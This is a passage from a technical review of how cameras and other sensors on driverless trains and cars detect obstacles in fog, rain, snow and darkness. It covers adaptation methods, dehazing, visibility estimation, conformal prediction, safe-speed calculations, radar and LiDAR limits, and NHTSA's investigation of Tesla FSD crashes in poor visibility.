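Lavoie and colleagues consider the mean teacher brittle, because a detector trained only on clear images may label objects in foggy images too poorly for the process to start. They replaced it with DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They added a detection network on top and trained it on about 3,000 clear street scenes, keeping DINOv2's weights frozen so that this training could not overwrite what the model had learned. This teacher labelled all the new images once, before the student's training began. The student also learned to produce features similar to those of a smaller DINOv2 model.

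The method beat the best earlier result by 2.3 points on Foggy Cityscapes. It gained 7.6 points on BDD100K, whose images differed from the training images mainly in the streets and the camera. The vehicle runs only the small student. *Diffusion Domain Teacher* (2025) instead builds its teacher on a frozen image-generating model, which also adds no computing on the vehicle.

A large teacher model can still miss objects in bad weather if its detection network was trained only on clear images. To reduce these misses, *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* describes an adapter, SLE, that feeds local texture information from a smaller network into DINOv2. Training updates only the adapter, the last block of DINOv2 and the detection parts.

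The students of this teacher were tested on ACDC's images of real bad weather, after training with 400 unlabelled images per condition. They scored higher than students trained with the method of Lavoie and colleagues, by 4.0 points in fog, 6.3 in snow, 9.5 in rain and 1.9 at night. The gains in rain and snow are encouraging because unmodified detectors lose more there than in fog. But each condition has only about 100 test images, so chance may account for part of the difference. For example, using the larger of the teacher's two versions instead of the smaller raised the score by 4.1 points in rain but changed it by at most 0.3 points in the other conditions.

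The DINOv3 method in the table above needs no bad-weather images. One part trains the detector to reproduce which regions of an image DINOv3 treats as related, such as two patches of the same car. Another part feeds DINOv3's features into the detector, so the vehicle has to run DINOv3 on every frame. Used alone, the first part raised the average AP50 over the five conditions from 44.2% to 45.8%, while the second raised it to 50.4%.

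Rain at night remains difficult, and AP50 is 29.0% even with DINOv3. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), which adds small learned inputs to a network, reports 47.8%. In the examples shown in *GIFT* (2026), most other methods fail severely in these conditions.

Choosing a detector with better pretraining can help more than adapting an older one. Abedi and colleagues trained RF-DETR, which builds on DINOv2, only on clear street scenes, and it scored 56.1% on Foggy Cityscapes. The best earlier adapted detector in their comparison scored 45.5%.

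### Removing the weather before detection

Image restoration estimates what the scene would look like in clear air and passes the result to the detector. For fog, software can solve the fog equation for the clear image J:

J = (I − A(1 − t))/t

A dehazing method first has to estimate the transmission t for every pixel. The dark channel prior (DCP), from 2009, uses the fact that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel that is dark in at least one colour. If even the darkest pixel in a patch is bright, the brightness probably comes from airlight. Newer methods train a network on pairs of foggy and clear images.

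Restoration makes the image more like those the detector was trained on, but it adds no information about the scene. Dividing by the transmission t also amplifies the noise. At a distance of 200 m and a visibility of 200 m, noise of 2 grey levels becomes 40.

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) compared restoring foggy images with training the detector on them. They rendered simulated street scenes, half at night, in clear air and in fog at three visibilities. They trained YOLOv8-m detectors on clear or foggy images and tested them on 7,188 images for each visibility. The table gives the AP50 for vehicles in per cent.

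| Training images | Processing before detection | Visibility 165 m | Visibility 100 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Clear | DCP | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Clear | DehazeFormer, a restoration network | 58.5 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
| Fog of the same density | None | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The detector trained on clear images scored 69.2% in clear air and lower in fog. The best restoration method at each visibility recovered 40 to 50% of this loss. Training on foggy images recovered all of it in the two thinner fogs and 89% in the densest. At 100 m visibility, the fog-trained detector scored above 69.2%, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to the fog fading out the background while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 m, remained visible.

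The comparison favours training on fog, because the test fog came from the same program as the training fog. Real fog is less predictable, and in the Waymo experiment described earlier, training on artificial fog alone did not help on real fog. The simulated images also lack real camera noise. Panwar and colleagues used a separate detector for each fog density and did not test these detectors in clear air.

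The restoration methods were also at a disadvantage because the detector had never trained on restored images. In tests on aerial photographs in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), methods that removed haze poorly or produced unstable textures lowered the AP of a detector trained on clear images by 3 to 8 points. The differences between methods were much smaller when the detector had trained on restored images.

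*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also finds that training with fog is more reliable than restoration for detecting drones. Restoration helped most when the detector had not already adapted to fog.

### Why a better-looking picture may not help

Panwar and colleagues also trained DehazeFormer further on their own pairs of clear and foggy images. In the thinnest fog, its output then matched the clear originals far more closely than DCP's did, but the detector scored 60.9% on it, compared with 62.7% on DCP's. DCP exaggerates contrast, which looks unnatural but gives the detector strong edges.

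Their main measure of faithfulness was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE)

MSE is the average squared error over all pixels. The further-trained DehazeFormer reached 26.4 dB. DCP reached 13.0 dB, which is lower than the 14.0 dB of the unprocessed foggy image.

PSNR hardly changes when a small obstacle disappears. In the earlier example, a person 860 m away covers about 70 of the train camera's 12 million pixels. Suppose the person differs from the background by 100 grey levels and the restoration erases the person. This adds 0.06 to the MSE, which is about 148 at 26.4 dB, so the PSNR falls by only 0.002 dB.

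Training a network to minimise this error can even lead it to erase obstacles. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all clear images that fit the foggy one, weighted by their probability. If a faint patch on the track has a 1% probability of being a person, this output shows the person with 1% of their true contrast, for example 1 grey level instead of 100.

A generative restoration model usually produces one plausible image instead of an average. In the same example, it would show an empty track most of the time but could occasionally add a person who isn't there. Simpler methods can also create halos and distort edges. These artifacts matter most for small, distant objects.

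### Training restoration and detection together

Developers can reduce these problems by training the restoration network and the detector jointly, so that missed objects also count as restoration errors. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) compares this with separate restoration. On artificial rain, YOLOv8 alone scored 53.1%, the best separate restoration method raised this to 79.9%, and joint training reached 82.5%. On artificial snow, the scores were 60.8%, 80.5% and 83.0%. With two other detectors, joint training improved results on RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs, by 1.4 points.

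*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) reports a much larger gain, of up to 13 points on real foggy images, but this is from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Its method estimates whether the fog is light, medium or heavy and then uses a different restoration network for each, which avoids overprocessing thin fog. *PhysDNet* (2026) recovered 3.1 of the 5.7 points (55%) that YOLOv8 lost when the researchers added dense artificial fog to real road images. This is slightly more than the best restoration recovered in the simulated streets.

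*From Fog to Failure* discusses how restoration can also worsen detection in clear weather. A vehicle that uses restoration should therefore be able to switch it off when the air is clear.

### Adapting during operation

Test-time adaptation continues the self-training while the vehicle is driving. The vehicle does not need to store the original training images, and the detector can adjust to a kind of fog the developers did not anticipate.

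Abedi and colleagues simulated this with RF-DETR and the training images of Foggy Cityscapes. They fed in the images one at a time, each only once and without labels. The teacher, which is also the detector in use, labelled each image, the student learned from it, and the teacher's weights then moved 0.1% of the way towards the student's. The training error gave less weight to doubtful labels. Afterwards, they tested the adapted detector on separate foggy images:

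| Version | AP50, all classes | AP50, people |
|---|---|---|
| Clear training only | 56.1% | 52.7% |
| Adapted without labels | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Trained on labelled fog | 60.8% | 57.1% |

Adaptation achieved about a third of the improvement that training on labelled fog images did, and a quarter for detecting people. Without the confidence threshold and the special weighting, the overall score was 56.3%, hardly better than without adaptation. All the fog was artificial, and the study does not report how well the adapted detector works in clear air.

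On a railway, this method could make the detector worse at finding obstacles. Street scenes usually contain several objects that the teacher can label. On an empty line, the teacher finds nothing to label for long periods, and every frame without labels trains the student to lower its confidence in possible objects. After an hour of empty track in fog, the detector might be less likely to report a person. Developers could prevent this by mixing labelled images into the updates, but the vehicle would then have to store those images on board.

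A changing network is also difficult to approve, because test results apply only to the weights tested. With α = 0.999 and ten updates a second, the original weights make up only 5% of the running average after five minutes. Two trains with the same software would soon have different detectors if one drove through fog and the other through snow. After an accident, investigators could reconstruct the detector's behaviour only if the train had saved its weights.

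A network that changes only between journeys is easier to test. The operator collects images in service, adapts a copy of the detector, tests the copy on a fixed set of labelled images and installs it if it misses no more obstacles than the current detector. The vehicle could also carry several fixed detectors and switch between them according to the estimated visibility. Testers would then have to check each detector and the switching rule.

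### RCW-YOLO, a detector for railways

Some researchers build weather handling into a rail detector. RCW-YOLO, which Wei, Hou and Niu, in *Research on Target Detection of Foreign Objects Intruding onto Railway Tracks*, developed for rain and fog in poor light, is a recent example. A small network estimates the strength of the rain or fog as a number ρ between 0 and 1. The detector then mixes the original image X with a brightness-corrected version C:

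X′ = (1 − 0.9ρ)X + 0.9ρC

One number controls both how much the image is changed and how strongly later parts of the network emphasise low-contrast areas. In weak rain or fog the image stays almost unchanged, which avoids overexposure and extra noise. A new loss function puts more weight on the edges of the bounding boxes, because rain and fog blur the edges of objects.

On the researchers' own test images of people, animals, rocks and vehicles, AP50 rose from 75.4% with the standard YOLOv11n to 84.6% with the new detector. The share of objects found rose from 73.2% to 79.3%, so the new detector still missed about one in five. It mainly missed small, distant objects in very heavy rain or fog and objects blurred by motion.

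Wei and colleagues do not state whether the rain and fog in their test images were real or added by augmentation. They took 3,134 images from public datasets and from their own photographs of a track on their university's grounds, then used augmentation to produce 11,788 images. They also give no separate results for rain, fog or distance.

The study's scores are probably too high because it split the images at random into training, validation and test sets only after augmenting them. Augmentation had turned each photograph into nearly four images on average, and 70% of all images went into the training set. If the split ignored which photograph an image came from, about 96% of the test images had another version of the same photograph in the training set.

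The improvement may also have little to do with weather. The new training error alone raised the AP50 to 86.2%, more than all the changes achieved together, and it only affects how the network learns to place its boxes. On a public railway dataset with good light and no rain or fog, RCW-YOLO scored 85.6%, compared with 80.2% for YOLOv11n. RCW-YOLO is faster and probably a better general detector, but its advantage in real rain and fog has not been proven.

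### The methods compared

The table shows changes in AP in percentage points. The changes are not directly comparable because the studies used different detectors and test images. A dash means the effect is unknown.

| Method | Images needed | Test weather | Change in bad weather | Change in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation and style mixing | Labelled clear images | Partly artificial | −1.3 to +1.8 in fog, −0.1 to +6.9 in rain at dusk | −1.4 to +0.3 |
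| DINOv3 guidance | Labelled clear images | Partly artificial | +4.0 in fog, +9.9 in rain at dusk | +2.9 |
| Self-training with DINOv2 and the SLE adapter | Labelled clear images, unlabelled bad-weather images | Real | +4.0 in fog, +9.5 in rain, +6.3 in snow, compared with an earlier DINOv2 teacher | – |
| Restoration with DCP | No extra images | Artificial | +6.6 to +16.6 in fog | – |
| Restoration matched to fog density | Pairs of clear and foggy images | Real | Up to +13 in fog | – |
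| Joint restoration and detection | Pairs of clear and bad-weather images, with labels | Real | +1.4 in haze | – |
| Adaptation during operation | Unlabelled images from service | Artificial | +1.5 in fog | – |
| RCW-YOLO | Labelled railway images | Unclear | +9.2 in rain and fog combined | +5.4 |

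## What can the vehicle do when the camera sees too little?

When fog hides obstacles from the camera, the vehicle has to detect that the camera sees too little and either slow down or rely on other sensors. The obstacle detector's output can be empty because the track is clear or because fog hides an obstacle, so the vehicle needs evidence from outside the detector to check whether its cameras still see well enough. This check is called degradation detection.

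### Measuring visibility from the image

Software can measure fog by watching how an object's brightness changes as the vehicle approaches it. By the fog equation, the difference between an object and the airlight A shrinks by the factor exp(−βd). If the object has brightness I₁ at distance d₁ and I₂ at a greater distance d₂, then

β = ln[(I₁ − A)/(I₂ − A)] / (d₂ − d₁)

With an airlight A of 200 and a visibility of 200 m, the dark object from the earlier example has a grey level of about 129 at 50 m and 167 at 100 m. Calculating the visibility from these grey levels and the correct airlight gives 200 m again. If the software takes A to be 210 instead, it gets about 240 m, so a 5% error in A makes it overestimate the visibility by about 20%.

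In the method from *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025), a stereo camera measures the distances to many landmarks while the car moves, and the software then fits A, β and the landmarks' true brightness all at once. On simulated roads with visibilities of 30 to 80 m, the typical error in β was 9 to 21%, depending on the dataset, compared with 66 to 84% for an older method that estimates A first.

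The researchers also recorded 52 drives in real fog. The true visibility was unknown, but the estimates separated thin fog from thick fog and followed a sudden thickening. The method works only by day and does poorly in countryside with few distinct features, such as that along many railway lines. In one simulated town with 30 m visibility, the software that tracks the landmarks failed completely. A vehicle should treat such a failure as a sign of bad visibility.

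Estimating visibility from a single image is less reliable, since a pale background may be fog or a white wall. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a dataset for aviation, cites a comparison of standard networks in which the best one classified visibility correctly 52% of the time. The task is easier at airports, where software can compare each camera image with a clear view of the same scene.

A train can do something similar, because it follows a fixed route past mapped objects. If the map places a signal mast 400 m ahead and the software cannot find it, the camera's range is probably below 400 m. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) recommends such plausibility checks against maps, satellite positions and wheel measurements. The software can also use the known spacing of the rails to calculate the distance at each height in the image.

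The camera may find the mast but miss a person next to it, because the mast is bigger and may stand out more from its background. The vehicle should therefore calculate β from the mast's loss of contrast, then use β to calculate how far away a small, low-contrast obstacle would still be visible. Lit signals are unsuitable for this because lamps remain visible through fog that hides unlit objects.

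### Checking the lens

Water, ice and dirt on the lens need a different check. *WoodScape* (2019), which presents a set of car camera images, distinguishes opaque soiling, such as mud, from transparent soiling, such as water, but notes that water often makes parts of an image opaque too. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each is covered. The vehicle can then start a cleaning system, though one that uses water works only until its tank is empty. It can also switch off the affected functions or lower its confidence in them. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes all three responses.

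A drop on the lens can also affect some functions more than others. In an example from *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), the software still detected a bus behind the drop but marked the road there badly. A check that only tested whether detections continued would have missed the problem.

For trains, the position of the dirt matters more than its total area. In the example train camera, a 3 mm drop on the windscreen spans about 230 pixels and covers only 0.3% of the image. If the camera is mounted 3 m above straight, level track, a 4 m wide strip starting 200 m ahead covers a patch about 150 pixels wide and 115 high. One drop over that patch can therefore blur all the track beyond 200 m. A lens check for trains should test the patch separately and set a much stricter limit for it.

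### Why a detector can be confident and wrong

The detector's confidence is an incomplete warning sign because it does not reveal missed objects. The table gives further results from the ACDC tests by Mahin and colleagues, for detecting people with the medium-sized detector YOLO11m. The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all four classes.

| Condition | Reports of people that were right | People found | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
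|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 55% | 2.1 points |
| Fog | 72% | 45% | 1.9 points |
| Rain | 72% | 42% | 1.6 points |
| Snow | 81% | 47% | 1.6 points |
| Night | 74% | 36% | 1.4 points |

At night the detector missed almost two thirds of the people, but the detections it did report were about as reliable as in clear weather, and its confidence values matched that reliability slightly better. A vehicle that monitored only these values would not have detected the problem. The change of streets and camera may again explain part of the drop in people found.

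During training, the detector processes millions of image patches without an object and learns to give them a low score. A patch of fog with a hidden person looks like one of these empty patches, so the detector rejects it with no sign of uncertainty. Running several differently trained networks and measuring how much their outputs differ helps with faint, unfamiliar objects, but not in dense fog, because all of the networks will classify the patch as empty.

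A more direct test would be to insert an artificial person into a copy of the current frame, with the faint contrast a real person would have at a given distance in the measured fog. If the detector misses the figure, the vehicle cannot count on detecting a real person at that distance. The test would require an extra run of the detector, and it would only be as reliable as the visibility estimate and the artificial figure.

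### Tests for unfamiliar images

Another type of check compares each image with the training images. A typical version describes the image by a list of feature values f from inside the network, and computes its distance from the average μ of the training images:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how much the features normally vary and which ones vary together. If D exceeds a threshold, the image counts as unfamiliar and the vehicle slows down or stops. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection.

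The method is not yet reliable enough for railways. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report on safe.trAIn, a German project that built a sample safety case for a driverless regional train. They consider reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes necessary during operation, but the project could not show that it had solved the problem of unreliable behaviour in rare cases. It did not address monitoring the network's uncertainty during operation.

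How familiar an image looks is also an unreliable measure of how well the camera can see. A train in a new colour may look unfamiliar even when the camera sees it clearly. And if developers train the detector on many foggy images, as the previous section recommends, fog becomes familiar and the test stops reacting to it. The vehicle therefore needs a separate measurement of how far it can see, especially when the training covers fog well.

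### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a detector's past errors into a safety margin with a mathematical guarantee. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to railway signals. They labelled 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines and used three existing detectors. The basic procedure is:

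1. Set aside labelled images that the detector did not train on, for calibration.
2. For each signal that the detector finds, measure how many pixels its box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole signal.
3. Sort these n values and choose an accepted error rate α. Take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Enlarge every new box by that margin.

With 999 values and α = 10%, the margin is the 900th smallest value. If the new image comes from the same mixture as the calibration images, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when all the values are sorted. The chance that it is no larger than the margin is therefore at least 90%, whichever detector is used.

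In one test, boxes from the YOLOv5m detector had to grow by an average factor of 1.35 in each direction, and then contained 93% of the signals. For obstacle detection, such a margin could help decide whether a person might be on the track, since the vehicle would brake if the enlarged box touched the track.

But the 93% covers only signals that the detector had found. Adding margins to boxes can't recover an obstacle that has no box. Andéol and colleagues also tried to guarantee that the boxes in an image would together cover at least 90% of the signal area on average. With YOLOv5m and one other detector, no margin achieved this before further training, because the detectors produced no box to enlarge in too many images.

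Engineers can instead apply the guarantee to the confidence cut-off. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose the highest cut-off τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. With 100 images and a miss budget α of 20%, the average in the calibration images may be at most 19.2%. The small deduction allows for chance.

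### Why the guarantee fails when the weather changes

The guarantee holds only on average over the mix of weather in the calibration images. Suppose 95% of these images are clear and 5% foggy, and the detector misses 8% of objects in clear air and 48% in fog. The average miss rate is 10%, so the detector meets a 10% limit. But fog can last for hours, and a train that drives through it for an hour misses almost half of the objects in that time.

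Taylor and colleagues measured this with the allowed share of missed objects set at 20%. A single cut-off for all the weather in DAWN, the collection of web images described earlier, missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On another dataset, a cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night.

Separate cut-offs for each condition brought the miss rate back within budget, but they caused 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in DAWN and 43 to 117 at night, too many for a train to brake for each one. Even at the lowest cut-off, the detector missed 11 to 18% of the objects, so no cut-off could guarantee a lower miss rate. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1% appropriate, far below these rates.

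Separate cut-offs also require the vehicle to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not isolate fog. Even a correct label such as "fog" would be too coarse. The guarantee also does not cover objects that the annotators could not see. Conformal prediction is useful for setting margins in known conditions, but the vehicle needs another way to detect when those conditions have ended.

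### How fast the vehicle may go

Once the vehicle knows how far it can see, it can calculate a safe speed. Solving the stopping-distance formula for v gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table shows the highest speed, in km/h, from which the vehicle can stop within the distance it sees. The deceleration of 2 m/s² for packed snow is an assumption.

| Distance seen | Train (a = 0.7 m/s², t = 2 s) | Car on wet road (a = 4 m/s², t = 1 s) | Car on packed snow (a = 2 m/s², t = 1 s) |
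|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 | 33 | 26 |
| 50 m | 25 | 59 | 44 |
| 100 m | 38 | 88 | 65 |
| 200 m | 55 | 130 | 95 |
| 400 m | 80 | 190 | 137 |

The distance in the first column must be that at which the system reliably detects the least visible relevant obstacle. This distance can be much shorter than the reported visibility. In the earlier example with a visibility of 200 m, the limit for a single pixel falls from 188 m to 95 m if the object differs from its background by 25 grey levels instead of 100. The train may then run at only 37 km/h instead of 54 km/h.

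Errors in the visibility estimate can also make the train run too fast. If the software estimates β 20% too low, it calculates a sight distance of 250 m when the true distance is 200 m, and the train runs at 62 km/h instead of 55. If an obstacle then appears at 200 m, the train hits it at about 30 km/h. A safe rule should therefore use the lowest plausible visibility and let the speed rise again only after the view has been good for some time. This rule can run in simple, predictable software, even if a neural network supplies the measurements.

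A train also needs distance to slow down. If it enters a fog bank at 120 km/h and its camera can see only 200 m ahead, it needs about 690 m to slow to 55 km/h, and until then it is going too fast to stop within 200 m. It therefore has to be warned before it reaches the fog, by visibility meters beside the line, weather forecasts or trains ahead. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which each of the company's driverless taxis collects weather data and shares them with the others in its city.

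### What slowing down costs

A train covers ten kilometres in 5 minutes at 120 km/h, 11 minutes at 55 km/h and 24 minutes at 25 km/h. On a busy line, a slow train also delays the trains behind it. Yan and Bengtsson propose a reduced-speed mode for level crossings where the weather is too bad for reliable detection. It would affect only the approach to each crossing, so it would delay trains far less than running slowly along the whole line.

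Drivers normally run at full speed in fog on lines with signals, because the signalling system keeps trains apart. Railways may therefore object that this demands more of automatic trains than of drivers. Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. An automatic train that could always stop within its sight distance would be safer than today's trains, but much slower in fog. The formula shows how much speed would be lost, but whether to require this is a decision about acceptable risk.

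Stopping can be more dangerous than driving slowly, especially on a motorway. If a car stops in its lane where drivers can see 50 m, a driver who arrives at 100 km/h on the wet road, with the values from the table, hits it at about 88 km/h. If the car had continued at 59 km/h, the same driver would have slowed to its speed after closing only about 28 m of the gap. The car should therefore keep moving at a safe speed until it can leave the road or reach a protected place, unless it can no longer see enough to do so.

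On a railway, the signalling system protects a stopped train from the one behind. But passengers are hard to evacuate from a train stopped in a tunnel or on a bridge, and a GoA 4 train has no staff on board to keep them from climbing out onto the track. If some of the track ahead is still visible, it is usually better for the train to continue slowly to the next station.

Operators can avoid many of these situations by setting operating limits that include the weather. The *safe.trAIn* project page of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, lists climate and weather among the conditions that such limits have to record. Thomas and Conrad favour dividing these conditions very finely, so that testers can check each combination separately. For example, the limits could allow 80 km/h in rain by day with at least 400 m of visibility, and a lower speed at night. Such limits only work if the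 vehicle can measure the conditions they name, so a phrase such as "no heavy fog" is too vague.

### What radar keeps and loses

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. It works in darkness, and fog hardly weakens the signal because most car radars use a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. This makes radar the most useful addition to the camera in dense fog, when the image contains no information for software to recover.

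Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they scatter the waves more. Yan and Bengtsson cite measurements from 1988 in which rain affected radar more than any other weather did. The received power is proportional to

exp(−2γr)/r⁴

where r is the distance and γ depends on the rainfall rate. At 77 GHz, rain of 25 mm/h weakens the waves by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre in each direction. A radar that could just detect an object at 200 m in clear air would then detect it at about 165 m. Echoes from the drops themselves reduce the range further, and wet snow or ice on the radar's cover can weaken the signal as well.

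Radar's greatest weakness is that it measures direction imprecisely. The width of its beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 4 mm, an antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam of 0.04 radians, which is about 8 m across at a distance of 200 m. A person on the track and a metal mast beside it may then appear as one object. Larger antennas narrow the beam, but metal rails, masts and fences still produce many unwanted echoes.

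In a railway field test that Yan and Bengtsson describe, radar found more obstacles than a camera, particularly at long distances, but was worse at locating them and telling them apart. They accept that radar merges nearby obstacles, since the train has to brake for either. They are more concerned that it may overlook small objects, such as rocks and even children. On roads, the potential benefit of radar is large, since weather at least partly blocks the camera's view in about half of the K-Radar frames.

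### What LiDAR keeps and loses

LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works day and night. Kageyama (2024), in *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*, mounted a camera, two headlights and nine LiDAR units on a truck and recorded people at distances from 50 to 600 m. With all nine units, the system detected a person up to 400 m away more than 90% of the time. At night, it found a person at 300 m whom the camera alone had missed. Kageyama estimates that reaching 500 m would take 14 units.

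The tests were carried out from a stationary truck and did not include bad weather. Fog would shorten the range considerably, because LiDAR uses near-infrared light, which fog droplets scatter about as much as visible light, and the pulse crosses the fog twice. For an obstacle 400 m away, about 9% of the clear-air signal would remain with a visibility of 1,000 m, but only six millionths with a visibility of 200 m. LiDAR has an advantage over headlights in that light scattered by nearby fog returns before the obstacle's echo, so the sensor can often separate the two.

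Rain and snow mainly cause false alarms, according to *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for LiDAR Point Cloud Rail-Obstacle Detection in Complex Weather* (2024). Wet rails reflect much of the laser light away from the lidar sensor, as a mirror would, so parts of them disappear from the scan. Snow has the opposite effect and makes the echoes brighter. Filters that remove raindrops and snowflakes from the scan cannot correct this, because the surfaces themselves reflect the light differently.

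The researchers therefore trained the LiDAR network together with a camera network, so that it learned more about shapes, and then ran it without the camera. On their railway data, which include rain and snow, the predicted and true areas overlapped by 87% on average over all classes. This is a good result for labelling the scene, but it does not show how far away a train would detect an obstacle.

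The system in *End-to-end railway obstacle detection enhanced by point cloud segmentation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detected 90% of cubes with 15 cm sides within 50 m. It also removed 82% of the false points that rain caused. A train that relied on a 50 m range alone could run at only 25 km/h.

### What thermal cameras keep and lose

Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects emit, so they need no lamp, and people and animals usually stand out from a cold track. Yan and Bengtsson rate the cameras' robustness in darkness and fog as medium to high. The advantage in fog depends on droplet size. The cameras typically use wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which pass well through fog with very small droplets, but droplets of about 10 micrometres scatter them strongly.

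Rain evens out the temperatures of wet surfaces, which reduces contrast in thermal images. Even without rain, a rock or fallen tree often has almost the same temperature as the ballast around it. Thermal cameras can therefore help confirm that a person is on the track, but not that the track is free.

Ćirić, Pavlović and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Train Operation Obstacle Detection Based on Night Vision System*, cite a study in which a detector using thermal images identified objects on tracks at night with 83% accuracy. Their own system used an image intensifier, which amplifies the little available light. It detected people on a completely dark Serbian line, but they tested it in clear weather. In fog, an intensifier would also amplify the scattered light.

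The table summarises the differences.

| Sensor | Fog | Rain | Snow | Weakness in any weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast quickly with distance | Streaks, drops on the glass, reflections | Hidden outlines, blocked lens | Needs light |
| Radar | Keeps almost its full range | Loses some range | Keeps most of its range unless wet snow or ice covers it | Imprecise direction, small objects |
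| LiDAR | Loses range quickly | False points, missing wet rails | False points from flakes | Few points on distant objects |
| Thermal camera | Some advantage in thin fog | Less contrast between wet surfaces | Warm bodies stand out, others do not | Obstacles as cold as the track |

### Combining the sensors

A vehicle can be set to brake when any sensor detects an obstacle, or only when several do. Suppose that in fog the camera misses 40% of obstacles and the radar 10%, and that their errors are independent. The system then misses 4% of obstacles if one detection is enough to trigger braking, and 46% if both sensors must detect the obstacle. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since heavy snow can impair both sensors at once. Braking on a single detection also means braking for the false alarms of both sensors.

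Kageyama's system lets the LiDAR override the camera. When laser points form a cluster on the track, the software sets the probability that an object is there to 1, and it labels the object "unknown" if the camera cannot identify it. This is a sensible way to avoid missing obstacles at night, but in heavy snow a cluster of flakes could stop the train.

It would be better to adjust the weight of each sensor to the conditions. When the measured visibility is 100 m, an empty camera image is not evidence that the track is clear 300 m ahead, so the vehicle should rely on the radar at that distance. A network trained in clear weather to combine sensors may not make this adjustment by itself, because the camera was nearly always right during training.

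The sensors also have to be aligned with each other. If the camera and the radar are misaligned by a tenth of a degree, their measured positions for an object 860 m away differ by 1.5 m, more than the width of the track. Vibration and temperature changes can cause such errors, so the vehicle has to check the alignment regularly.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla, the best-known defender of driving with cameras alone, began removing radar from its new cars in 2021. It argues that cameras are cheap, while every additional sensor has to be bought, calibrated and maintained. Elon Musk, its chief executive, says conflicting radar and camera readings make driving less safe because the software must decide which to rely on. Tesla also argues that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, so millions of customers' cars can supply rare scenes for training. Supporters add that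 human drivers rely on their eyes.

Waymo uses cameras, radar and LiDAR because they complement each other, especially in bad weather. It heats and cleans the sensors automatically so that the cars can stay in service. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice, and reduces speed when the road becomes slippery. Waymo also sets rules for when its cars may operate in each place. By October 2025, it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow.

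If radar detects an object in fog where the camera shows none, the disagreement suggests that the camera may no longer see far enough. The vehicle can then slow down until it has more information, which causes delay but is rarely dangerous. Rain and snow do increase LiDAR's false alarms, which gives some support to the argument about conflicting signals, but removing the second sensor would also remove this warning.

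Learning from a large fleet helps with unfamiliar images, and the evidence on pretrained models in the earlier sections suggests it could help a great deal. But it can't restore contrast that fog has reduced below the camera's noise. Human eyes have the same limit, so people have to slow down in fog. A camera-only car can be safe in fog if it reliably detects how limited its view is and slows down enough. This is why US investigators have examined Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

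The case for using several sensors rests more on physics than on published measurements. Waymo does not report how much each sensor contributes in fog or snow, and Kageyama's direct comparison with a camera alone covers only darkness. But radar's advantage in fog comes from its longer wavelength, so a camera system cannot gain it through training.

The case for additional sensors is stronger for trains than for cars. A train costs far more than a car, so the price of a radar matters less, and railway fleets are too small to collect images on Tesla's scale. Trains also need to see much farther. At a visibility of 200 m, a car that relies on cameras can still drive at normal speed on most roads, while a train has to slow to less than half its usual speed. No sensor described here has yet been shown to confirm a free track over 860 m in dense fog, so a train with several sensors would still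 have to slow down, though possibly not as much.

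## What do vehicle tests and crash records show?

A benchmark score measures only how well a detector interprets images. Whether a vehicle hits something also depends on its camera checks, its brakes, the road surface and, in most cars, whether the driver takes over in time. A US investigation of Tesla provides the best-documented example of several of these failing in poor visibility.

### Nine crashes with Tesla's Full Self-Driving

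Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. It is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in reduced visibility. By the end of the investigation's first stage, on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the nine killed a person and another injured one.

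NHTSA is investigating whether FSD's degradation detection, which checks that the cameras can still see well enough, fails to detect impaired visibility and warn the driver. The alleged defect is this failure, not the cameras' poor visibility in fog. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

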